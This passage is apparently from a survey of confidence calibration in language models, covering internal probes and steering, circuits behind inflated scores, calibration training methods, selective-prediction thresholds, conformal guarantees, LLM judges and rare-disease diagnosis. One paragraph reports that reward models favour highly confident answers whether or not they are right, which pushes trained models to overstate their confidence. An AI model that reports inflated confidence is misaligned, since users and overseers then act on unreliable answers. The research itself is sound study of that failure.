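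In Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. The probe was applied to activations from before the model began to answer, so it measured how hard a question was for the model and could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

The two directions were almost at right angles. Their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This measure is 1 for identical directions, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Sets of ten directions for each quantity were about as far apart as randomly chosen sets. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it when it writes the number.

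But the angle depends on how researchers measure it. The similarity rose to 0.26 when Miao and Ungar subtracted average activations for low values from those for high values instead of training probes. It fell to −0.63 when one prompt asked for both a confidence score and a solution. They attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning, but the model had not written any reasoning when they measured its activations at the end of the prompt, which asks for the score before the solution. The cause must therefore lie in the request itself.

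To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers use steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running. On mathematics problems, steering moved Mistral 7B's mean stated confidence from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. Miao and Ungar then chose a steering strength for each question to make the stated score match the accuracy probe's estimate. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. This shows that the stated number can be controlled, but anyone with access to the activations could report the probe's estimate instead.

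Some of the benefit of changing a model along an internal direction may have little to do with what that direction represents. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) trained models to use directions that represent how ambiguous a question is, which improved calibration. Training with random directions also improved calibration, but by less. Studies of internal directions therefore need to compare against random directions before attributing a gain to what a direction represents.

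### When the model computes its score

A model could compute its confidence only when a user asks for it, or compute it while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested these two possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then instructions to rate confidence. A language model's activations at one token cannot depend on later tokens, so the activations at the line break cannot reflect the request for a rating.

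Four kinds of experiment pointed to the line break as the place where the model stores its assessment:

- **Steering.** Changing the activations at the line break moved the stated score, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. The same change at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break it did nothing.
- **Restoring.** The researchers replaced the answer's activations with averages, which pushed confidence to the lowest class. Putting back the original activations at the line break alone restored part of the score.
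- **Swapping.** Activations taken from the line break of a low-confidence answer lowered the score of a high-confidence one, although the question and answer stayed the same.
- **Blocking.** With a short prompt, preventing the colon from reading the line break changed about 21% of the scores. Preventing it from reading the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control.

The blocking result is the weakest of these, because blocking left most scores intact. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues describe storage and retrieval as the main route to the score, but not necessarily the only one.

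They also found that the stored information is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

### The components that raise the score

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, asked which parts of a model produce high scores on wrong answers. They studied the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. The search for the responsible components had five steps:

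1. Take the questions that the model got wrong. For each, make a second prompt that replaces the wrong answer with the correct one and leaves everything else unchanged.
2. Measure the model's preference for high scores just before it writes the number. The measure is the mean logit of six high numbers (70 to 99) minus the mean logit of six low ones (0 to 30). Changes in this gap had a correlation of 0.82 with changes in the stated score for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.
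3. Keep the pairs in which the correct answer sharply lowers the gap. In these cases, the model prefers a high score for its own wrong answer but not for the right one.
4. Estimate how much each connection between components contributes. The estimate multiplies the difference in a component's output between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the gap to that output, averaged over five points between the prompts. Adding up the connections gives a score for each component.
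5. Check the result by intervening. Keeping only the top 2,000 to 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections was enough to preserve 70% of the effect, and removing the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap.

The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, nearly all of them were MLP blocks, while two attention heads also played a large part in Llama. At least eight of the top ten were the same across datasets. Some early blocks in Llama's top ten had no effect when the researchers changed them one at a time, so they probably only pass information along.

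A control experiment changed the interpretation of these findings. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect", but the correct answer is "politician". The researchers replaced wrong answers like this one with the correct answer, a synonym of it, another plausible wrong answer ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Across many questions, each of the four replacements lowered the preference for high scores by a similar amount, 7.7 to 8.7 logits. The components therefore respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is correct.

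This is compatible with the richer assessment that Kumaran and colleagues found. They studied why scores differ between answers, in a larger model that also used the low end of the scale. Zhao and colleagues selected confident errors and looked for what raises their scores.

They then changed the top ten components in two ways while the model wrote its score. One method replaced each component's output with its average from the prompts with correct answers. The other subtracted part of the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. The table gives ECE, using the subtraction strength that worked best on each dataset. The last column shows Platt scaling of the finished scores.

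| Model and questions | Unchanged | Output replaced | Difference subtracted | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 | – |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 | – |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.026 |

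Changing ten components had a large effect on ECE, which supports the claim that they help cause the inflation. As a remedy, though, this performed worse than Platt scaling in all four comparisons, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that it works better. The gains may come largely from lowering scores in general. When they increased the strength of the change from 0.5 to 0.6 for Llama on PopQA, ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020 but the Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161, which suggests that the new scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

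Zhao and colleagues also note that the ten components are only part of the system that produces confidence scores, and that an average difference fits individual answers imperfectly. Rewording the request for a score preserved only six to eight of the ten components. The circuit search also worked on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but Zhao and colleagues did not compare models before and after instruction tuning, so they cannot tell whether that training created the circuit.

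### Certainty as the default

How often a model is overconfident depends heavily on how it expresses uncertainty. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3 4B short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, so the model can't know whether it is in the blue box. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of 300 such cases when it completed a sentence and could write "might", in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

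The last figure counts every 5 as certain and every lower score as uncertain. The prompt had the model rate its confidence in "the answer to the yes/no question" without answering it first, so some 5s could mean certainty that the story leaves the matter open. But the model also gave a 5 in the cases where the story did settle the question, so its ratings did little to distinguish settled questions from open ones.

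To find the cause, the researchers used transcoders, which break down an MLP block's computation into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. They identified 20 features that push the model towards words such as "might". Switching these off reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero. Switching off the 20 features most specific to certainty changed nothing. In this model, certainty seems to be the default, and a small group of features has to override it.

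Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the sentence task. It corrected 30 of 82 when the model could answer "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 in the numeric task, where the model already gave "5" an average probability of 95%. The same internal signal can therefore change a model's words without changing its confidence score. The study tested only one small model, which answered without written reasoning.

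### Instruction tuning and reward models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities of all four answer letters. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the chat format that these models expect added another 2.7 points to ECE. Over both steps, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

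One likely cause is the reward model used in training from human feedback. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often give higher scores to highly confident responses, whether or not they are correct. If "95% confident" scores higher than "60% confident" for right and wrong answers alike, training will push the language model's stated confidence towards 95% in both cases.

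Training on automatically checked answers avoids this preference but doesn't reward a model for lowering its confidence scores either. If a model gets 1 point for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, its reward doesn't depend on the confidence it states.

### Higher scores for a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message, and then asked the model for a confidence score. Across the six models, the mean score was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with verbal labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

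In this experiment each model rated all four options of every question, so three quarters of the answers presented as its own were wrong, and many were answers it would not have chosen. The scores for the four options should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. The effect also appeared on open-ended questions.

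The cause is not entirely clear, because the wording of the percentage prompt also changed, from "your answer" to "the answer". Either way, asking about an answer as though the user had supplied it improves calibration and requires no retraining. It helps some models less than others; for Llama 3.1 70B, percentage scores differed by only 1.5 points.

### Training with a reward for calibration

RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues, adds a Brier penalty to the reward for a correct answer. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the stated confidence, the reward is $y-\lambda(y-p)^2$. For a question that the model gets right with probability $a$, the expected reward is

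$$a-\lambda\bigl[a(1-p)^2+(1-a)p^2\bigr]$$

This is highest when $p=a$, so accurate scores earn the most. At that $p$ it equals $a-\lambda a(1-a)$, which rises with $a$ if $\lambda$ is at most 1, so the model cannot gain by deliberately giving wrong answers and rating them at zero.

Wang and colleagues found that the penalty worked less well in practice. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with four methods: GRPO, which rewards only correct answers; RLCR; C²GSPG, which adds a confidence term and scores answers by their token probabilities; and their own method, RLCM.

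RLCM interrupts the model's reasoning at several points and has it answer immediately, four times at each point. A probe learns to predict from the model's activations what share of these answers is correct. The model is rewarded for a correct final answer. It also gets a bonus for the gap between the probe's average score at points where at least half of the forced answers are right and its average score at the other points. This bonus rewards activations that make promising reasoning easy to distinguish from unpromising reasoning.

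RLCR's scores are concentrated on a few values, C²GSPG's lie in a narrow band near the top, and RLCM's cover a much wider range. The table compares accuracy with mean score on easier mathematics problems (MATH-500), hard competition problems (AIME 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Each cell gives accuracy, then the mean score, which is calculated from the published accuracy and calibration error.

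| Training | Source of score | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Probe added later | 0.89, 0.69 | 0.37, 0.57 | 0.48, 0.41 |
| RLCR | Stated confidence | 0.89, 0.95 | 0.36, 0.68 | 0.38, 0.94 |
| C²GSPG | Token probability | 0.90, 0.82 | 0.36, 0.79 | 0.33, 0.80 |
| RLCM | Probe | 0.89, 0.76 | 0.36, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |

C²GSPG's mean score stayed near 0.80 whether the model was right 90% or 33% of the time. RLCR, which had no science in its training, gave lower scores on the hard mathematics problems but not on the science questions. RLCM's scores followed accuracy more closely, though they were too low on the easy problems.

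Part of RLCM's advantage comes from using a probe. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, RLCM's ECE was 0.091, compared with 0.101 for the original model with a probe and no further training. The form of the reward also matters. When every version had the same kind of probe and only the reward differed, a Brier penalty on the final answer led to an ECE of 0.317 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.123 for RLCM.

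Calibration training may work mainly by improving how the model turns information it already has into a confidence score. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compared activations before and after such training and found that the late layers had become more selective in assigning high confidence, and that the trained model tended to be uncertain when it was wrong.

### ESMA

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, propose ESMA, which trains a model without calculating gradients. It makes many copies of the model and adds small random changes to the weights of each. Every copy answers a question and, in a separate conversation, says yes or no when asked whether it knows the answer. A copy earns 2 points for a right answer with "yes", 1 for a right answer with "no", 1 for a wrong answer with "no" and nothing for a wrong answer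 with "yes". The next version of the model combines the random changes, and those from higher-scoring copies count more.

The continuous score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Before training, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After training, scores for right answers moved towards 1 and those for wrong answers towards 0. AUROC reached about 0.75 at all three sizes; the 3B model had started at 0.60. The improvement also held for invented facts that one model had learned beforehand, so it did not depend only on recognising familiar topics.

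Better separation did not always mean fewer confident errors. The published rates imply that the 3B model wrongly claimed to know the answer to 9.9% of all questions before training and 15.3% afterwards. This share rose in four of the five models tested. Before training, those four claimed to know the answer to only 15% to 36% of questions. Training made them claim knowledge more often, usually but not always correctly.

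### A failed attempt at distillation

Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute, so Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single attempt, a confidence score reflecting how often it would be correct in ten. The model answered 2,000 training questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers set the target score, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Unlike ordinary agreement among samples, this score requires an answer key, so a model that repeats the same mistake ten times gets a target of 5%. Because the ten-attempt score uses the answer key, its reported AUROC of 0.999 does not show how well sampling could work on questions without one.

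The pre-registered plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training on wrong answers. This removed almost every example with a low confidence target, and the model learned to write 95% confidence nearly every time. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell by 7.6 points, and the plan's rules required the study to stop.

Cacioli then ran an exploratory version with all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, while a control with randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. On multiple-choice exam questions, the gain was smaller, from 0.535 to 0.616. However, the model learned to use almost only two scores rather than a graded scale. It scored 494 of 1,000 trivia answers at 5% and 498 at 95%, probably because 85% of the training questions had either no correct answers or ten.

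Neither score was calibrated, since 22% of the answers given 5% confidence were right and 23% of those given 95% were wrong. The model made about 114 errors at 95% confidence, compared with at least 405 at or near the top of the scale before training. But training also reduced the number of correct answers from 572 to 497 out of 1,000.

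## Thresholds, abstention and passing cases on

A system with a confidence threshold acts without a check on any answer that scores above it. Otherwise, the system can decline to answer, which is called abstention, or pass the case to a second model or a person. Abstention leaves the user without help. A second model adds expense and delay, and may make the same mistake. A person costs more and may approve a wrong answer because the system proposed it.

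### The risk–coverage curve

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually also lowers the error rate among the accepted answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call this error rate the selective risk. At a threshold $t$,

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac{\text{accepted answers}}{\text{all answers}}, \qquad \text{risk}(t)=\frac{\text{wrong accepted answers}}{\text{accepted answers}}$$

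The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. In the earlier example of three models that each get 900 of 1,000 answers right, a threshold of 0.95 accepts 500 answers from model B, 5 of them wrong, and 500 from model C, 30 of them wrong. At 50% coverage, the risk is therefore 1% for B and 6% for C. Both curves end at 10% risk at full coverage. Model A gives every answer the same score, so its curve is a single point, at full coverage and 10% risk.

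The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the AURC gives confident errors too much weight. If a system makes one error in 1,000 answers, the error adds 0.0075 to the AURC when it has the highest score, but only 0.0007 when its score is in the middle. This is because, if the highest-scored answer is wrong, the risk is 100% when the system accepts only that answer, and it falls slowly as the system accepts correct ones.

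Their alternative, the AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of cases and averages the result over all coverage levels. Under this measure, the same error adds 0.0010 at the top of the confidence ranking and 0.0005 in the middle. The table breaks ties at random.

| Model | Risk at 50% coverage | Risk at 100% coverage | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10% | 0.100 | 0.050 |
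| B | 1% | 10% | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| C | 6% | 10% | 0.072 | 0.040 |

The choice between them can change which score looks best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 kinds of confidence score on six datasets, and switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking on five. Extra weight on confident errors may suit a company that accepts only the predictions with the highest scores. But both areas average over thresholds the company will never use. Once it has chosen a threshold, the risk and coverage at that point are more informative.

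### Saturated scores allow few thresholds

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that a company can move along the curve one answer at a time only if every answer has a different score. In the earlier example of ties, a model scored 940 answers at 0.95 and 60 at 0.60. The company can accept 940 answers or all 1,000, but no threshold selects the most reliable 500.

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, measured this limit in 25 combinations of nine language models and three sets of yes/no questions. Stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 usable levels, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of cases shared a single level. On one dataset, GPT-4o mini's scores ranked the cases well but used only two levels, so its risk–coverage curve had two steps.

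When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six combinations they tested. On biomedical questions, GPT-4o mini's ranking score fell from 0.936 to 0.580, about what random numbers would give. Asking ten separate sub-questions and combining the answers with a trained formula raised the median number of levels to 228, but it took ten times as many calls, and the AURC improved in only 10 of the 25 combinations and worsened in 12.

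A coarse list of thresholds can have the same effect as a coarse score. For the two models with available token probabilities, 65% to 94% of the scores were above 0.99, where thresholds spaced 0.005 apart cannot separate them. With those thresholds, GPT-4o mini could answer at most 5% of cases while keeping errors to 5%. Temperature scaling spread the scores over more of the scale, and the share of cases it could answer rose to between 63% and 75%. Scaling did not change the order of the answers, so a company that stored its thresholds at full precision would have gained nothing from it.

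### Setting a threshold from costs

If a company knows what an error and a check cost, it can calculate its threshold. Suppose an error costs $c_{\text{err}}$, a check costs $c_{\text{check}}$, and a check always finds the error. Accepting an answer that is right with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{err}}$, which is less than the cost of checking when

$$p > 1-\frac{c_{\text{check}}}{c_{\text{err}}}$$

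*Odds Law* (2026) states this result, known as Chow's rule, for calibrated scores. If an error costs $200 and a check $10, the threshold is 0.95. With Model B, accepting the 500 answers scored 0.99 costs $1,000 in errors and saves $5,000 in checks. Model C's answers scored 0.99 are right only 94% of the time, so accepting 500 of them under the same rule costs $6,000 in errors, $1,000 more than checking them all.

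Costs can also be hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver. Instead of relying on costs, they let the user set a maximum error rate and look for the threshold that meets it with the highest coverage.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Their method needs a held-out set of labelled cases that played no part in training. It searches for the threshold as follows:

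1. Sort the cases by score and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the accepted cases and calculate a binomial upper bound on the error rate, as in the section on measures of the tail.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more cases. If not, try a higher one.
4. Repeat until the search has narrowed to one threshold. With 5,000 cases this takes 13 attempts, so each bound may fail with only a thirteenth of the total permitted probability.

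Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes and was right about 93.5% of the time. They set a target error rate for the accepted photographs and allowed a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. With a target of 1%, the network accepted 78.6% of new photographs and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

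Conformal risk control gives a different guarantee. *CARE* (2026) sets out the theorem behind it, which needs a loss between 0 and 1 that cannot rise as the system becomes more cautious. One such loss is 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With $n$ labelled cases and a target of $\alpha$, the method picks the lowest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{(\text{errors accepted at } t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

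The expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$. If the 1,000 answers in the example are the labelled cases and the target is 1%, accepting the 500 answers at 0.99 meets the target for Model B, because 6/1,001 is 0.6%, but not for Model C, because 31/1,001 is 3.1%.

This version limits accepted errors as a share of all cases. If a system accepts only a tenth of its cases, a limit of 1% of all cases allows an error rate of 10% among the accepted ones. A company that wants to limit the error rate among accepted cases needs another method, because raising the threshold can increase that rate. Of the ten answers in the opening section, one of the five that score above 0.90 is wrong, as is one of the two that score above 0.975, so raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975 increases the error rate from 20% to 50%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes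 a method for such cases called Learn-Then-Test, which calculates an upper bound on the risk at each candidate threshold and corrects for the number of candidates. It works even if the risk rises and falls as the threshold increases.

Conformal risk control keeps the error rate within its target on average over all the labelled sets a company might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that this guarantee allows the threshold from one particular set to have a true error rate above the target. A binomial bound at 95% confidence is stricter, because at most 5% of labelled sets would produce a threshold that exceeds the limit.

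### When the cases change

Both guarantees assume that the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. More precisely, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that any order of old and new cases is equally likely. The model, the prompt and the scoring method must also stay the same.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails. On 1,172 school science questions, they used a binomial bound to hold errors among accepted answers to 10% with 95% confidence. In each of 500 trials, they chose the threshold on one half of the questions and tested it on the other.

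Even without any change in the questions, the error rate on the test half exceeded 10% in 11% of trials for Qwen3 4B and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labelled questions, but the binomial bound is valid at any sample size. A more likely explanation is that they tried 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple testing, and that the error rate on the test half also varied by chance.

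They then raised the share of hard questions in the test set to half, while easy, medium and hard questions each made up a third of the labelled set. The error rate now exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama. Qwen's average error rate was still 9.9%, so many of its breaches of the 10% limit were probably small. With separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, neither model's error rate exceeded 10% in any trial.

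In that experiment, a question counted as hard if the model itself had low confidence in it, which ties the groups to the threshold. Salem and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, using a different model to measure difficulty. A single threshold still broke the limit in 31% of trials for Qwen and 36% for Llama.

Changing the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning did more damage. Qwen's answers that passed the old threshold then had an error rate of 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold, chosen on labelled answers to the new prompt, lowered the rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Making the prompt's wording more formal had almost no effect.

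*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) proves that when the cases change, the expected loss rises by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new cases, which is the largest difference between any event's old and new probabilities. If hard questions grow from a third to half of the total and each kind of question otherwise stays the same, the distance is 17 percentage points. A guarantee of accepting errors on at most 1% of cases then becomes a guarantee of at most 18%, which is little use. The company can restore the original guarantee with fresh labelled cases, but it first has to notice that its cases have changed.

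### Automated judges and second opinions

Companies increasingly use language models to check the output of other models. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested six such judges in October 2026. One was GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The other five were decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, TypeSafe AI's jev, Liquid AI's d1, Cloudflare's clef and a Perplexity model called pplx.

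The test had 9,852 items from six datasets and covered five kinds of error: false facts, invented facts, conflicts with a supplied source, internal contradictions and failures to follow instructions. For each item, the judge decided whether a response contained one particular kind of error. The judge's confidence score was the probability of the verdict it chose, so the lowest possible score was 0.5.

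GPT-6 Sol had an overconfidence gap of 0.16 and an ECE of 0.157. GPT-6 Luna was slightly worse, at 0.18 and 0.187. The other four had gaps of 0.04 to 0.12 and ECEs of 0.083 to 0.136. The models differed much more at the top of the scale. GPT-6 Sol gave scores of 0.9 or more to 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. Clef, whose scores were the most spread out, gave such scores to 25% of its decisions, which included 10% of its errors.

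Suppose a company accepts every decision scored 0.9 or more and has a person check the rest, and the person finds every error in that group:

| Judge | Decisions to check | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 12% | 31% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 53% | 47% |
| clef | 75% | 90% | 10% |

Clef misses few errors partly because it sends three quarters of its decisions to a person. For both clef and GPT-6 Sol, a decision scored below 0.9 was roughly three times as likely to be wrong as one scored higher. The two judges therefore differ mainly in where their scores lie on the scale, and a fair comparison would set a separate threshold for each so that both had the same coverage. Clef was also less accurate on all five kinds of error, so its 10% is a share of a larger number of wrong decisions. Liu and colleagues note that GPT-6 Sol stated its probabilities when asked,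 while the decision models returned theirs directly, so the type of score may explain part of the difference.

A threshold that works for one kind of error may fail for another. Across the decision models, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in the overconfidence gap and the choice of model only 15%. When GPT-6 Luna looked for conflicts with a supplied source, it was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95.

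Liu and colleagues also tested cascades, in which a model passes its least confident cases to another model. For each kind of error, they used the three most accurate decision models, starting with the best. They tried passing on between 0% and 50% of cases at each of the two steps and reported the combination of percentages with the highest balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty responses the judge catches and the share of sound responses it accepts.

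Choosing the best of 36 combinations and measuring its success on the same items exaggerates the gain. The researchers therefore also chose the rates on four fifths of the items and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Kind of error | Best decision model alone | Cascade, best rates | Cascade, rates tested on other items | GPT-6 Sol |
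|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| Invented facts | 82.7 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 82.0 |
| Conflict with source | 82.7 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 82.7 |
| Internal contradiction | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Instructions not followed | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 78.9 |

On the first three kinds, passing on the least confident 20% to 30% of cases gained 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single model, or 1.6 to 2.8 with the stricter test. The cascades did about as well as GPT-6 Sol at 1% to 3% of the cost. Their small lead over it was no longer statistically significant under the stricter test. Even that test somewhat favors the cascades, because the researchers chose and ordered the models using all the items.

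For internal contradictions, passing on any cases lowered accuracy. A second model helps only if it is right where the first is unsure, and here the models tended to fail on the same items. Of the contradiction items that at least one of pplx and another decision model got wrong, both were wrong on 51% to 57%. A majority vote of the three models did worse than the cascade on every kind of error, since two weaker models could outvote the strongest.

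A cascade does not correct the first model's confident errors, because the first model never passes those cases on. Liu and colleagues did not include GPT-6 Sol in any cascade, but if it came first and kept every decision it scored 0.9 or higher, 69% of its errors would never reach the second model.

### Rare diseases and the limit on coverage

No threshold can select correct answers that the model didn't produce. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use this simple fact to test whether a target is possible before comparing any scores. Suppose a system gets a share $p$ of its $N$ cases right, and a company wants to accept a share $c$ of them with an accuracy of $T$. The accepted group must contain $TcN$ right answers, but only $pN$ exist:

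$$TcN \le pN \quad\Rightarrow\quad c\le\frac{p}{T}$$

If a model is right on a fraction $p$ of all cases, its accuracy at coverage $c$ cannot exceed $p/c$. It reaches this limit only if its scores rank every right answer above every wrong one. Model B is right 90% of the time, so it could answer at most 91% of cases at 99% accuracy. With its actual scores, it can answer 50% of cases at that accuracy.

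The ceiling is rarely a problem for accurate systems but can rule out inaccurate ones. In an August 2026 study, Jiang and colleagues gave language models the recorded symptoms of 2,000 patients and asked for five possible diagnoses, with a confidence score for each. For the less rare diseases, seven of eight small open-weight models ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33% to 41% of cases. For ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than ten people in a million, the eight models did so in 0.7% to 4.6% of cases. If half of their answers had to be correct, they could therefore answer at most 1.5% to 9.2% of the ultra-rare cases, however good their confidence scores were.

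The scores were little help in detecting this. For the largest of the small models scored for confidence, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, ECE rose from 0.42 on the less rare diseases to 0.73 on the ultra-rare ones. The AUROC of its average token probability fell from 0.79 to 0.36, so wrong diagnoses usually scored higher than right ones, and a threshold on that score would have favoured them.

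The same model's stated confidence still ranked its ultra-rare diagnoses very well, with an AUROC of 0.905. But the model was right in only 4.3% of these cases, so even with a perfect ranking, at most 43% of the diagnoses in its most confident 10% could have been right. In practice, the most confident group its scores could separate held 16% of the cases, and 16% of those diagnoses were right. Llama 3.1 8B had so many tied scores that its most confident group held 92% of the cases.

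Changing a model's answers can raise the ceiling, but better thresholds and recalibration cannot. Two larger DeepSeek models, one of them tested with and without written reasoning, got 15.8% to 22.4% of the ultra-rare cases right, enough to make 50% accuracy at 10% coverage possible. All three versions reached that target when ties were broken in their favour, but only one did when ties were broken at random. Four of the eight small models are also no longer ruled out if the right disease only has to appear among the five suggestions.

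Another option is to pass the case to a different kind of system. Jiang and colleagues built a program that compares a patient's symptoms with published profiles of 8,553 diseases, and it ranked the correct ultra-rare disease first in 25.6% of cases. Among the 10% of cases with the highest top score, 46% of the diagnoses were right, compared with 81% when they selected cases by the gap between the two highest scores. A patient with many recorded symptoms gets high scores for many diseases, and subtracting the second-highest score from the highest removes this shared increase.

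The gap also worked better for Exomiser, a tool that clinicians already use to rank genes. Its top score could not be used to pick out the most confident 10% of cases, because 228 cases were tied at the cut-off. Selecting by the gap gave 29.0% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for all ultra-rare cases. But in tests on scientific articles and medical terms, the gap was worse than the top score at detecting whether a list contained any right answer. Jiang and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from unlabelled scores alone which of the two will work better, so a hospital would need labelled cases to decide.

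The 81% figure is probably too high for new patients. The same curators wrote many of the patient records and disease profiles, sometimes from the same publication. Jiang and colleagues had already removed symptoms that only the patient's own publication supported. When they used a stricter rule and removed every symptom that publication mentioned, the program's accuracy fell to 5.2% on all ultra-rare cases and 12.3% on the selected 10%. The team considers this rule too strict because it also discards symptoms that other publications confirm.

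Selecting by the gap also excluded all 217 patients with one or two recorded symptoms, while keeping about a quarter of those with more than fifteen. Yet the program was right for 19.4% of those 217 patients, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven symptoms.

A statistical guarantee would be hard to obtain here. To certify 80% accuracy at 10% coverage, a hospital would need about 26,600 ultra-rare cases. Diagnoses of patients with the same disease also tend to be right or wrong together, so the study's 939 ultra-rare cases carry only about as much information as 300 independent ones. When Jiang and colleagues chose thresholds on some diseases and tested them on others, the error rate exceeded the promised limit in 11% to 44% of the trials, compared with 13% to 23% when they divided the patients at random. The first range is more realistic, because a clinic will regularly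 see diseases missing from its labelled cases.

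## Incidents in which deployed systems reported high confidence

A confident error does harm when somebody acts on it. Court filings and body-camera footage from two American arrests show in unusual detail how police officers acted on wrong matches to which face-matching software had given high confidence scores.

### The "100% match" in Reno

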